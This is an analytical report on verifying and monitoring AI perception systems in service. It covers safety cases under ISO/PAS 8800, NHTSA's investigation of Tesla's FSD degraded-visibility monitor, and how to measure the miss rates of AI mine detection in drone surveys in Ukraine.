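The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on operation that covers collecting field data, assessing new risks and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. If a manufacturer retrains a model, the clause also covers validating and approving it again before release. For SMIRK, that would mean repeating the subgroup tests, because a retrained detector or monitor could fail on different people.

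Neither document gives manufacturers a limit on how often the system may miss a pedestrian. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that there is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions.

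### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

Critics of safety cases worry that developers who have already decided to release a product will select evidence that supports the release. Developers usually write the argument and have some control over what counts as success. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, which lets whoever writes the case decide what the word means.

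SMIRK shows how this could happen without intent to mislead. The test used a 3% limit where the written requirement implied 1%, two collisions counted as passes, and the average hid the road worker's results. The verification report still concluded that the model met every requirement.

One remedy is to include the case against the claim. Ratiu and colleagues write "challenge claims", which state how each part of an argument could be wrong, and then look for evidence that supports these challenges. For SMIRK, a challenge might be that the monitor rejects people in unfamiliar clothing. Anyone looking for evidence of this would have found it in the subgroup results. The method depends on someone thinking of the right challenge, and developers may not look hard for reasons to delay their own product.

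Independent reviewers have less reason to withhold criticism. SMIRK had separate verification engineers, formal inspections of its requirements and peer review, yet the conflicting limits remained in the published paper. Independent reviewers therefore also need to compare each result with the original requirement. Publishing the evidence lets others make this comparison, but companies may resist. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

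Field data can overturn a conclusion that both developers and reviewers accepted, but only if the developers can't change the limits when the results are bad. A manufacturer could file its limits and planned responses with a regulator before release. It would then have to justify any later change, such as raising a limit from 1% to 3%, to someone outside the company.

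## Tesla's system for detecting degraded camera vision

A regulator can also demand safety evidence once a product is on the road, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is doing with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a human driver's supervision, and it relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead. Its runtime monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the cameras' view and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the monitor failed to recognise the conditions or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA has not decided whether this is a safety defect.

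### Why the cars need a monitor

Tesla's cars used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone. Tesla developed the monitor as part of that change and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update.

Radar measures the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does. A car with radar and cameras can check one against the other, but a car with only cameras has to estimate image quality from the images themselves. Glare that hides a vehicle from FSD may therefore also cause errors in the system that detects degraded vision.

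With FSD, the driver is the fallback and has to decide whether the weather is suitable, and the monitor should warn when it no longer is. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers in the first crashes might not have known that choosing the operational design domain (ODD) was their responsibility. The German test drone, by contrast, had written limits that its software checked.

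NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions the car can't clear, such as low sun, fog and airborne dust. It generally leaves out rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

### Nine crashes

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in glare, fog or dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The agency must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

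By then the count had reached nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, adds six recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024, it was investigating whether FSD failed to detect or respond properly to poor visibility. In 2026, the allegation was that the monitor failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Every camera stops working well in thick enough fog, but the driver of a supervised car can compensate if they find out in time. If the monitor fails too, the driver may keep relying on a system whose cameras no longer capture the road clearly.

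NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses to its questions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* applies this finding to the reviewed crashes in general, but NHTSA was describing the additional ones. The finding can't apply to every crash, since the fatal one involved a pedestrian.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. The dates suggest a connection, although NHTSA does not state one. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

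According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean it would have prevented those three, and even Tesla did not expect it to change the other six. With only nine crashes, the true share of such crashes that the update might have affected could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%, even if the nine were a random sample, which they are not. The six recent incidents could be more informative if some of the cars had the updated monitor.

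NHTSA wrote that the available data "raise concerns" about the monitor both as first released and as later updated. Concerns at this stage justify further investigation but are not a finding of a defect. The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in glare and dust. Its failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many times it warned a driver properly and no crash followed.

### Counting the monitor's errors

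NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla. Several concern two versions of the monitor's software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The table lists some of the requests and what an engineer could learn from the answers.

| What NHTSA requested | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences | How often the monitor misses poor visibility and how often it warns needlessly |
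| The decision threshold, with the date and reason for each change | Whether Tesla accepted more misses to get fewer false alarms |
| The number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Whether the monitor learned from conditions like those in the crashes, and whether Tesla tested it on them |
| Ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor | Whether the labels are sensible |
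| Greatest detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much warning of an obstacle the car can expect |
| Conditions the system cannot recognise | Where the driver gets no help from the monitor |

The error counts would be of little use without the number of examples of each condition, because a good overall rate can hide a bad rate for one condition, as in the earlier example of day and dusk. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 clips, 950 with fog and 50 with dust, a monitor could detect the degraded vision in 90% of the clips overall but in only 10% of the dusty ones.

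Someone also has to decide which clips count as degraded. If they choose clips that look hazy to a person, the monitor learns to recognise haze, but the earlier tests of monitors showed that an unusual picture is only a rough guide to failure. Choosing clips in which FSD failed to detect a vehicle teaches the monitor to recognise failure, which is what the driver needs to know about. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe the logic that classifies visibility as degraded, so the answer may show which approach the company took.

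For every update, NHTSA also requested the expected and actual reductions in crashes. This is a harder test than whether the monitor's score improved, because a monitor could detect fog more often but still too late to prevent any crashes.

### From obscured view to takeover

NHTSA asked Tesla for the length of each delay between the moment glare or fog comes into view and the moment FSD hands over control:

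- from the obstruction first coming into view to the system recognising it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement

The agency also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it hands over. For a driver who responds to the alert, the distance the car needs to stop is

distance = speed × (recognition delay + alert delay + driver's reaction time) + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

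Suppose, with numbers that are also invented, that a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when low sun washes out its view of a stationary vehicle. The monitor takes one second to recognise the glare and half a second to issue an alert. The driver then takes 2.5 seconds to start braking, after which the car slows by 6 m/s every second. The car covers 120 metres before braking begins and another 75 metres while stopping, 195 metres in all. If the monitor takes three seconds to recognise the glare instead of one, the total rises to 255 metres. An alert just before impact comes too late to help the driver, but an evaluator who scored each image separately might count it as a correct alarm.

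The monitor can warn the driver much earlier if it reacts to the fog itself instead of waiting until FSD has lost a particular vehicle. Even then, a warning may not be enough, because in fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react can stop in time only from about 82 km/h or less, with the same braking. The car therefore has to slow down as visibility falls, as a careful human driver would, and FSD is partly responsible for this because it controls the speed.

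The form of the alert affects how quickly drivers react. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at a phone or out of a side window can hear a chime but may not notice a yellow message. NHTSA had to ask Tesla why it made the change and request any study of the effect on safety. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. The change can't have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened the year before.

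Raising the monitor's threshold or softening its alert makes it less annoying. However, a higher threshold prevents alerts in some dangerous conditions, and more drivers may overlook a softer alert. Error counts would reveal only the missing alerts. To find out whether drivers overlook the alerts they get, Tesla would have to measure how drivers respond. NHTSA requested any such research, including reaction times and how the researchers recruited their subjects. Recruitment matters because Tesla employees or trained test drivers would probably react faster than an ordinary owner who has used FSD for months without incident. NHTSA also asked whether drivers can swipe the alert away.

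Reaction time also depends on what drivers believe about the system. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the cars have. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who asked about texting while using FSD. On a call with investors in April 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, he said that the car was "very insistent" that drivers watch the road and that Tesla would gradually relax this. Relaxing it probably lengthens drivers' reaction time, so the monitor would have to warn them earlier to leave the same margin.

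### Braking for nothing

Tesla's cars have also made the opposite error, braking suddenly on clear roads, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into this, PE22002, in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints (NHTSA, 2022).

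The agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. According to the closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. The deceleration therefore ranged from about 1.5 m/s², which is mild braking, to about 9 m/s², which is near an emergency stop. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. They usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

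| | Poor-visibility investigation | Unexpected-braking inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | about 3.2 million | 695,000 |
| Complaints made to NHTSA | 0 | 1,182 |
| Total reports, without duplicates | 9 | about 25,900 |
| Crashes | 9 | 0 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Position | engineering analysis opened March 2026 | closed June 2026 |

NHTSA said it closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the agency identified no collisions. Reports had also fallen, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. In February and March 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem, which may explain much of the fall. But complaints had risen around a recall, the start of the inquiry and press coverage, so fading publicity could explain some of the fall. NHTSA added that closing the inquiry does not rule out a defect.

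People notice false alarms but usually not misses, and the complaint figures reflect this. More than a thousand drivers complained to NHTSA about needless braking, but NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints for the visibility investigation. A company that adjusted its software in response to complaints would receive many reports of false alarms and almost none of misses.

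The table can't be used to work out how much one error rises as the other falls. The braking inquiry also covered ordinary cruise control and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and most of its reports did not concern fog or glare. Nobody has shown that Tesla's efforts to stop needless braking led FSD to miss real hazards, but NHTSA is looking into the possibility. It asked Tesla to list each change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking or slowing in poor visibility, with the error counts and any resulting increase in misses.

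### Crashes missing from the count

NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes through press reports or its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. It learned of the other two from Tesla. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. In these documents, NHTSA does not accuse Tesla of hiding crashes. Electrek reports that NHTSA has a separate inquiry into the company's crash reporting.

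A crash can be counted in this investigation only if someone knows that it happened, that FSD was engaged and that visibility was poor. The last is a particular problem because, if the monitor didn't recognise the glare, the car's log may contain no sign of it. A search of the logs for visibility warnings would therefore miss the crashes in which the monitor failed completely. NHTSA's 2024 definition mentioned poor visibility that the car had detected or a consumer had alleged. In 2026, the agency added poor visibility identified in assessments after a crash, which gives Tesla a reason to check the video as well.

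NHTSA also shortened the time window, from crashes in which FSD was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash in its 2024 letter to the last 15 seconds in its 2026 letter. A car at 108 km/h travels 450 metres in 15 seconds, so the shorter window should include most late handovers. It would leave out a crash in which FSD handed control to the driver in fog 20 seconds earlier and the driver never regained a clear idea of the road.

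Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. NHTSA requested monthly mileage for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, which would give an overall crash rate for each, but it didn't ask Tesla to separate the miles driven in fog or glare. Without that breakdown, nobody can calculate FSD's crash rate in poor visibility or compare it fairly with that of human drivers, who also crash in fog.

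Outsiders have even less information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal US crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly in use, and question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Their count isn't limited to crashes in poor visibility, so it can't simply be added to NHTSA's.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

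Tesla's main argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes. On the April 2025 call, Musk compared a car's cameras and neural network with a person's eyes and brain, saying both would have "the same strengths and weaknesses". He also cited cost, estimating that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, a robotaxi company that uses what he called "an expensive sensor suite". A cheaper system can go into millions of cars, and if it is safer than human drivers, it could prevent more crashes than a better one that few people can afford.

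According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese news item, Musk has also argued repeatedly in public that sensors can contradict each other, and that the resulting confusion is more dangerous than relying on one sensor.

When an analyst on the call asked about glare, fog and dust, Musk replied that glare does not blind the cameras because Tesla uses "direct photon count". A camera's sensor measures how much light reaches each pixel. Normally, an image processor turns these measurements into a picture that looks right to people, which can wash out detail near a bright sun. Tesla bypasses the processor and feeds the measurements directly to its network. Musk said that a car can then drive almost straight at the sun, and that in fog it probably does slightly better than the average person.

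The claim about glare is plausible up to a point. Raw measurements hold more detail than a processed picture, but a pixel can record only a limited amount of light, and any detail beyond that limit is lost. The claim about fog is harder to accept, because fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens and processing cannot restore it. Musk cited no test results on the call.

NHTSA has asked for those tests, for a list of the cars with the feature, and for an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asked whether Tesla changed the monitor's thresholds when it introduced photon counting. The question is sensible because a monitor tuned to one kind of image may misjudge another.

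The document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), refers to information on the limitations of Tesla's camera-only system. The papers Tesla had supplied included one called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what the company understood about those limitations, and has requested the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The paper's contents are not public, so its title is only suggestive.

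Press reports also offer evidence about what Tesla knew. Electrek reports that the company removed radar against its own engineers' advice. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 relays an Electrek story, Musk wrote privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no radar then available was good enough. These are allegations, and NHTSA has not made findings on them.

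Simple radar units have trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a metal sign, which can cause needless braking. However, removing radar didn't eliminate Tesla's phantom braking. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the switch to cameras alone, although the publicity around the inquiry makes the complaints hard to interpret.

The comparison with human eyes overlooks the fact that drivers in fog usually know they can't see far and can slow down before anything appears. To do the same, a camera-only car needs a working system for detecting degraded vision, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's system fails.

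The case for a second sensor is stronger for detecting degraded camera vision than for driving in general. Radar used as a monitor, like the lidar check described earlier, would only have to detect large objects that the cameras had not reported. Disagreement between sensors, which Musk treats as a source of confusion, is useful information for a monitor. The car can respond by slowing down and alerting the driver without working out which sensor is right. It is unknown whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Testing both designs in the same fog, dust and low sun would help answer that, provided the tests also counted false alarms.

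### The investigation in December 2026

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. The company could request an extension and ask NHTSA to keep parts of its reply confidential. Neither a public version of the reply nor a recall or closing document seems to have appeared by early December. 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as under way on 5 December.

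NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, so this one would be due by September 2027. NHTSA could then close the case, as it did with unexpected braking, or press for a recall, which might involve only another software update. Before accepting an update as a remedy, NHTSA would need evidence that the new monitor warns drivers early enough in glare, fog and dust, including in conditions like those in the six crashes that Tesla did not expect its last update to affect.

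## Checking accuracy in service: AI-assisted mine survey in Ukraine

NHTSA has to rely on Tesla for much of its evidence about what the cars' cameras missed. Mine-clearance organisations can check for misses more directly, because deminers may later search the same ground by hand. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a humanitarian organisation that clears mines in Ukraine, has used AI to analyse drone images since December 2023. Its study of the results reports how much hazardous land the teams mapped with the software's help, but gives no miss rate. Measuring a miss rate requires objects in known positions, possibly hundreds for each season, light level and type of ground.

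### How survey teams use the detections

Mine clearance usually begins with a non-technical survey, in which a team works out where explosives are likely to be without searching the ground. The team interviews residents, studies records and looks for visible evidence. Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* describes how NPA does this. Ukraine's national mine action centre assigns sites to the teams, usually villages near former front lines. Direct evidence, such as a visible mine or a crater, lets a team map a confirmed hazardous area. Indirect evidence, such as a second-hand report of minelaying, supports only a suspected hazardous area, which is usually much larger. If a team finds neither kind of evidence, it recommends removing the site from the national database.

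Drones photograph the ground in overlapping passes, and software joins the pictures into a map. NPA staff used to check each picture and mark every suspicious object themselves. Now they can upload the pictures to SpotlightAI, an online service from Safe Pro AI. It marks possible mines and other munitions on the surface. A person labels each mark as confirmed, suspect or removed, then exports the coordinates to mapping software. By October 2025, NPA had processed more than a million images this way, and reviewers had confirmed over 17,625 marks. Reviewers can remove false alarms, but they can find a mine the detector missed only if they also look through the unmarked images.

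Deminers use the finished map to decide where to clear. Surveying an area takes hours or days, while clearing it can take months or years. If the mapped boundary is too wide, deminers spend time clearing ground that has no mines, and if it is too narrow, some mines are left outside the area to be cleared.

### Many hazards from few sites

In the year from March 2024, NPA used SpotlightAI at 13.4% of the sites it surveyed. Those sites accounted for 76.4% of the confirmed hazardous area, 5.7 times their share of the sites surveyed.

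Htut explains that a clearance team returning to an area could run the software on it again, so SpotlightAI's total may include some land twice. This may be why that total exceeded the figure for all of NPA's surveys in September 2024. By October 2025, SpotlightAI's total had reached 5,250 hectares. NPA puts all the hazardous land it identified in Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, with or without AI, at just over 5,100 hectares, so the two totals can't be measures of the same thing.

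Even with better counting, we couldn't tell whether the software caused the difference. Htut doesn't report how teams chose sites for AI analysis, and that choice alone could produce the result. Teams have most reason to fly a drone, and so to have images to analyse, where residents have already reported mines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that NPA surveys 100 sites. Residents have reported minefields at 13 of them, and each of those 13 contains 6 hectares of hazardous land. The other 87 contain 24 hectares in total. If teams run the software only at the 13, those sites account for 78 of the 102 hectares, or 76%, even if the software finds nothing that staff would have missed.

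Neither percentage measures the miss rate. Calculating that would require knowing how many mines lay in the photographed ground, but the study counts only hazards that the teams found. One confirmed mine can be enough to classify a field as a confirmed hazardous area, so a detector that missed half the mines there might still lead to almost the same map.

Htut also compared two teams of two people in August and September 2025. NPA assigned them different sites at random and gave only one team SpotlightAI.

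| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Sites covered | 11 | 4 |
| Total area of the sites | 1,090,000 m² | 800,400 m² |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Size of those areas | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |

Htut concludes that AI did not speed up the surveys but appeared to make them more efficient and up to 2.85 times as accurate. "Accuracy" here means the share of the sites' area that a team confirmed as hazardous, which was 4.88% with AI and 1.71% without. That share depends heavily on how many mines were in the villages, and a team could raise it by drawing hazard boundaries too wide.

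Each team had only two hazardous areas, so one large minefield could explain the whole difference between the teams. The team with AI also spent twice as long flying drones. For each person-hour of flying, it confirmed about 1,450 m² of hazardous land, only slightly more than the other team's 1,380 m². Htut acknowledges that the study doesn't establish a cause and recommends larger samples. A fairer test would give the same images to reviewers with and without the software, then clear the ground to see what each group had missed.

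### The UN trials of May 2024

In *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*, Crowther and Shepel report a trial in which the organisers knew what was there. The United Nations Development Programme laid real mines and other munitions, without their explosives, at a site in central Ukraine, and seven organisations searched for them with drones. The main area held 27 items. The best team using only ordinary cameras found 78% of the surface items, which is consistent with 14 out of 18. With so few items, its true miss rate could be from about 6% to 48%. A team that added a magnetometer, which senses metal, found 67% of the buried items. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines.

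A second area, with six items in 5.75 hectares, was meant to test how the systems performed where mines are sparse. Faulty equipment, high winds and wartime flight bans prevented four of the seven teams from searching it. These results are for whole systems, including the people who reviewed the data, and there is no separate miss rate for SpotlightAI or any other detector.

### "All reasonable effort"

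The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) publishes the International Mine Action Standards. One of them, *Risk Management in Mine Action* (2019), defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", so gathering information is a way to reduce risk. Residual risk is what remains after an organisation has made "all reasonable effort" to find and remove explosives. An organisation has made that effort when further work would take more resources than the expected result could justify, and the standard then treats the residual risk as tolerable. Each country's mine action authority decides what this means in practice.

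Under UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009), land where a team found nothing can be released only if the search could reasonably have been relied on to find evidence of any explosives there. Whether a drone survey meets this condition depends on its miss rate.

The standards don't set a maximum acceptable miss rate. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an accompanying technical note, recommends that national authorities write specific criteria for releasing land after a survey. It also warns that explosives can remain because the search equipment could not detect them. Another note, *Residual Risk Management*, says it is "currently unclear" what counts as all reasonable effort in survey.

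Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, argued in the winter 2026 issue of *Counter-IED Report* that land should carry the same residual risk whichever method is used to release it. Unlike clearance, survey does not always involve searching the whole area. Teams use mine-detection dogs to shrink suspected areas, but he noted that nobody has properly measured how often the dogs miss explosives. Nobody has properly measured the miss rate for drone images either.

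### What an empty image can justify

A cautious operator might use the model's detections as grounds for treating land as hazardous, but never release land because the model detected nothing.

Once a person has confirmed a detection, surveyors still have to decide how much land around the mine to treat as hazardous. Keeley reports that surveyors, afraid of declaring mined land safe, often draw boundaries so wide that they are largely meaningless. He proposes measuring the distances between explosives found in an area and continuing to clear for six standard deviations beyond the mean. If the distances follow a normal distribution, fewer than one item in a million should lie further out. A few stray mines would break that assumption, and Keeley accepts that the method doesn't suit thinly mined land. It also needs records of where the outermost mines were, and a detector may have missed those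 mines.

The second half of the rule depends on how likely the land was to contain mines before the flight. If reviewers have removed all the false alarms, the chance that a plot without detections is mined is

chance = p × q / (p × q + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance, before the flight, that a plot is mined, and q is the chance that the survey detects nothing on a mined plot. Suppose p is 20% and q is 40%. If the survey detects nothing, the chance of mines falls from 20% to 9%. That helps in deciding where to search first, but 9% is far too high for a farmer to start ploughing. To lower the chance to 0.1%, q would have to be 0.4%.

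When a detector finds nothing in a set of images, that is stronger evidence against a whole minefield than against a single mine. A detector that misses each mine independently 40% of the time would miss every mine in a row of ten only about once in 10,000 surveys. But the misses may not be independent, because tall grass or burial can hide the whole row from the camera.

The rule is therefore right for a survey whose miss rate is high or unknown, but too strict to apply in every case. Where residents report no mines and the ground is bare, empty images could contribute to a decision to release land if someone has measured how often the detector misses the kinds of mine that might be there. Empty images may already influence decisions, because NPA's teams recommend removing sites from the database when they find no evidence.

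### Three ways to count misses

To estimate how many mines a detector misses, deminers fully clear plots chosen at random, including plots without detections. In an invented example, they clear every plot where the detector marked a mine and find 90 mines, all of which it had marked. They then clear 5% of the unmarked plots and find two more, so the unmarked plots probably contained about 40 mines in total. The estimated miss rate is 40 out of 130, or 31%. Dividing the two misses by the 92 mines found would give only 2%. The estimate is rough, because two finds are compatible with anything from about 5 to 144 missed mines.

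This method is expensive where mines are rare. *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, 2012) examined checks on land deminers had already cleared. In 2010, inspectors in five countries searched 7.1 million m² of such land again at a cost of about $5.9 million and found about six mines. If one mine remains in a plot of 1,350 m², searching 339 m² of it gives only a 25% chance of finding the mine.

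GICHD concluded that clearance was usually good and that the inspections added little confidence. Its own data give some reason to doubt that clearance was usually good. In one country, inspectors recorded two serious failures in 2010, but according to unofficial reports, 83 missed items were found on land already handed over. The inspectors had searched only about 1% of the land, so they were likely to find few items even if many remained.

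The operator can place inert or replica mines, as in the test described earlier. This costs less per known object and works where real mines are scarce. The people reviewing the images should not know where the targets are, or even which flights include them, because reviewers can also remove correct marks. Crowther and Shepel recommend letting targets settle for at least a week, and preferably a month or more. In the UN trials, the organisers had to lay the items the day before testing began, and disturbed soil or dead plants probably revealed some of the buried ones. Crowther and Shepel also call for a permanent test site.

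When deminers find a mine, the operator can check whether the detector marked it in the earlier drone images. UNMAS already expects organisations to record the type, depth, position and condition of each item. By March 2026, NPA had removed nearly 1,300 mines in Ukraine, some of them perhaps from areas it had photographed. Htut reports no such comparison. The records would take little effort to use, but they would overstate the detector's accuracy, because deminers mostly clear land where the survey found something and mines on unmarked land seldom enter the records. The fully searched plots can correct for this.

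Whichever method the operator uses, each object needs a label for season, light and ground. Surface and buried items also need separate counts, because a good result on the surface doesn't show how well the survey detects mines the camera can't see.

### How many objects each condition needs

If a detector finds all 300 known objects in a test, the formula from the Kansas mine trials puts its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. With three misses, the upper limit would be about 2.6%.

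That result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 300 objects came equally from summer, winter, bare soil and long grass, each condition had only 75, and the limit for each would be 3.9%. Reaching 1% in all four takes 300 objects per condition, or 1,200 in total. Combining three seasons, two light levels and three types of ground makes 18 conditions, which would need 5,400 objects. Few survey teams could manage that, so teams should start with the conditions in which they most want to rely on empty images.

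A regular check can use fewer targets if it only needs to detect a large change. Suppose the miss budget is 5% and the operator lays 100 targets in one condition. The table shows how often the check would raise an alarm at different true miss rates.

| Misses that trigger an alarm | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 79% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 55% | 94% |
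| 12 or more | 0.4% | 30% | 84% |

An alarm at ten misses is a reasonable compromise. If the detector's true miss rate is exactly at the 5% budget, the alarm goes off falsely about 3% of the time. It goes off about 94% of the time if the true rate is 15%, but only slightly more than half the time if the rate has doubled to 10%. An operator who can't accept that needs more targets or an alarm set at fewer misses.

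### The problem with checking repeatedly

A 3% chance of a false alarm applies to one check. If the operator repeats the check every month with new targets and the true rate stays at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.972¹² = 29%

With monthly checks in four conditions, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 75%. A detector well within its miss-rate budget triggers far fewer false alarms. At a true miss rate of 3%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% per check.

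Checking the results after every few targets and stopping when they look bad causes the same problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance. Sequential tests let the operator check the results at any time.

A simple one keeps a running score that starts at 1. It compares a miss rate of 15% with the 5% budget. Each miss multiplies the score by 0.15/0.05, or 3, and each detection multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89:

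score = 3ᵐ × (0.85/0.95)ᵈ

Here m is the number of misses and d the number of detections. If the true miss rate is 5%, the next target leaves the score unchanged on average, since 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (0.85/0.95) = 1. At a lower miss rate, the score tends to shrink. The chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 33, the total chance of a false alarm is at most about 3%, however often the operator checks the score.

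Six misses in the first 40 targets give a score of about 17, which is too low to trigger the alarm. Seven misses give about 56, which triggers it. If the true miss rate is 15%, the alarm takes about 60 targets on average to trigger, fewer than the 100 in the fixed check.

This test is slow to detect a decline that follows a long period of good performance. After 200 targets at a 5% miss rate, the score is down to about 0.00004, and a detector that then worsened to 15% would need about 200 more targets to trigger the alarm. Restarting the score each season makes sense for mine survey. Four restarts a year raise the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 11%, but the operator learns much sooner if the detector performs poorly in snow.

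Newer methods are designed to need fewer human labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a few human labels in each batch with many cheaper ones, for instance from another model. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit on the running error rate exceeds a fixed threshold. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead compares that lower limit with the error rate measured before deployment, plus a tolerance. Both methods depend on correct human labels. A person can't label a buried mine from a photograph, so labels for mine survey have to come from checks on the ground.

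*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test that uses a model's uncertainty in place of labels. Like the monitors described earlier, this test would be risky when the model draws no box around a mine.

### When to change the threshold, retrain or suspend

Many organisations monitor their models without knowing what they would do about a bad result. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 sources and found that organisations often watch for distribution shift, or data drift, instead of measuring errors. Watching for drift can warn a mine survey team early, for example when the first snow changes the brightness of its images. It can't give the team a miss rate, so the right response to a warning is to lay targets. It also can't reveal a change that leaves the images looking the same, as in the earlier example of mines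 and jar lids.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and more than ten US federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". How often to check was also an open question. The report mainly concerns generative AI, but a survey team faces the same questions and can settle them before the first flight, using the plan suggested in the table.

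| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Missed targets had boxes just below the threshold | Lower the threshold for that condition, using the cost rule described earlier |
| Missed targets had no box | Retrain with images from that condition, or use another sensor |
| Reviewers removed correct marks | Change the instructions or add a second reviewer |
| The miss alarm sounds in one condition | Stop using empty images as evidence in that condition |
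| Someone finds a mine on land released partly because of empty images | Suspend such releases and re-examine similar land |

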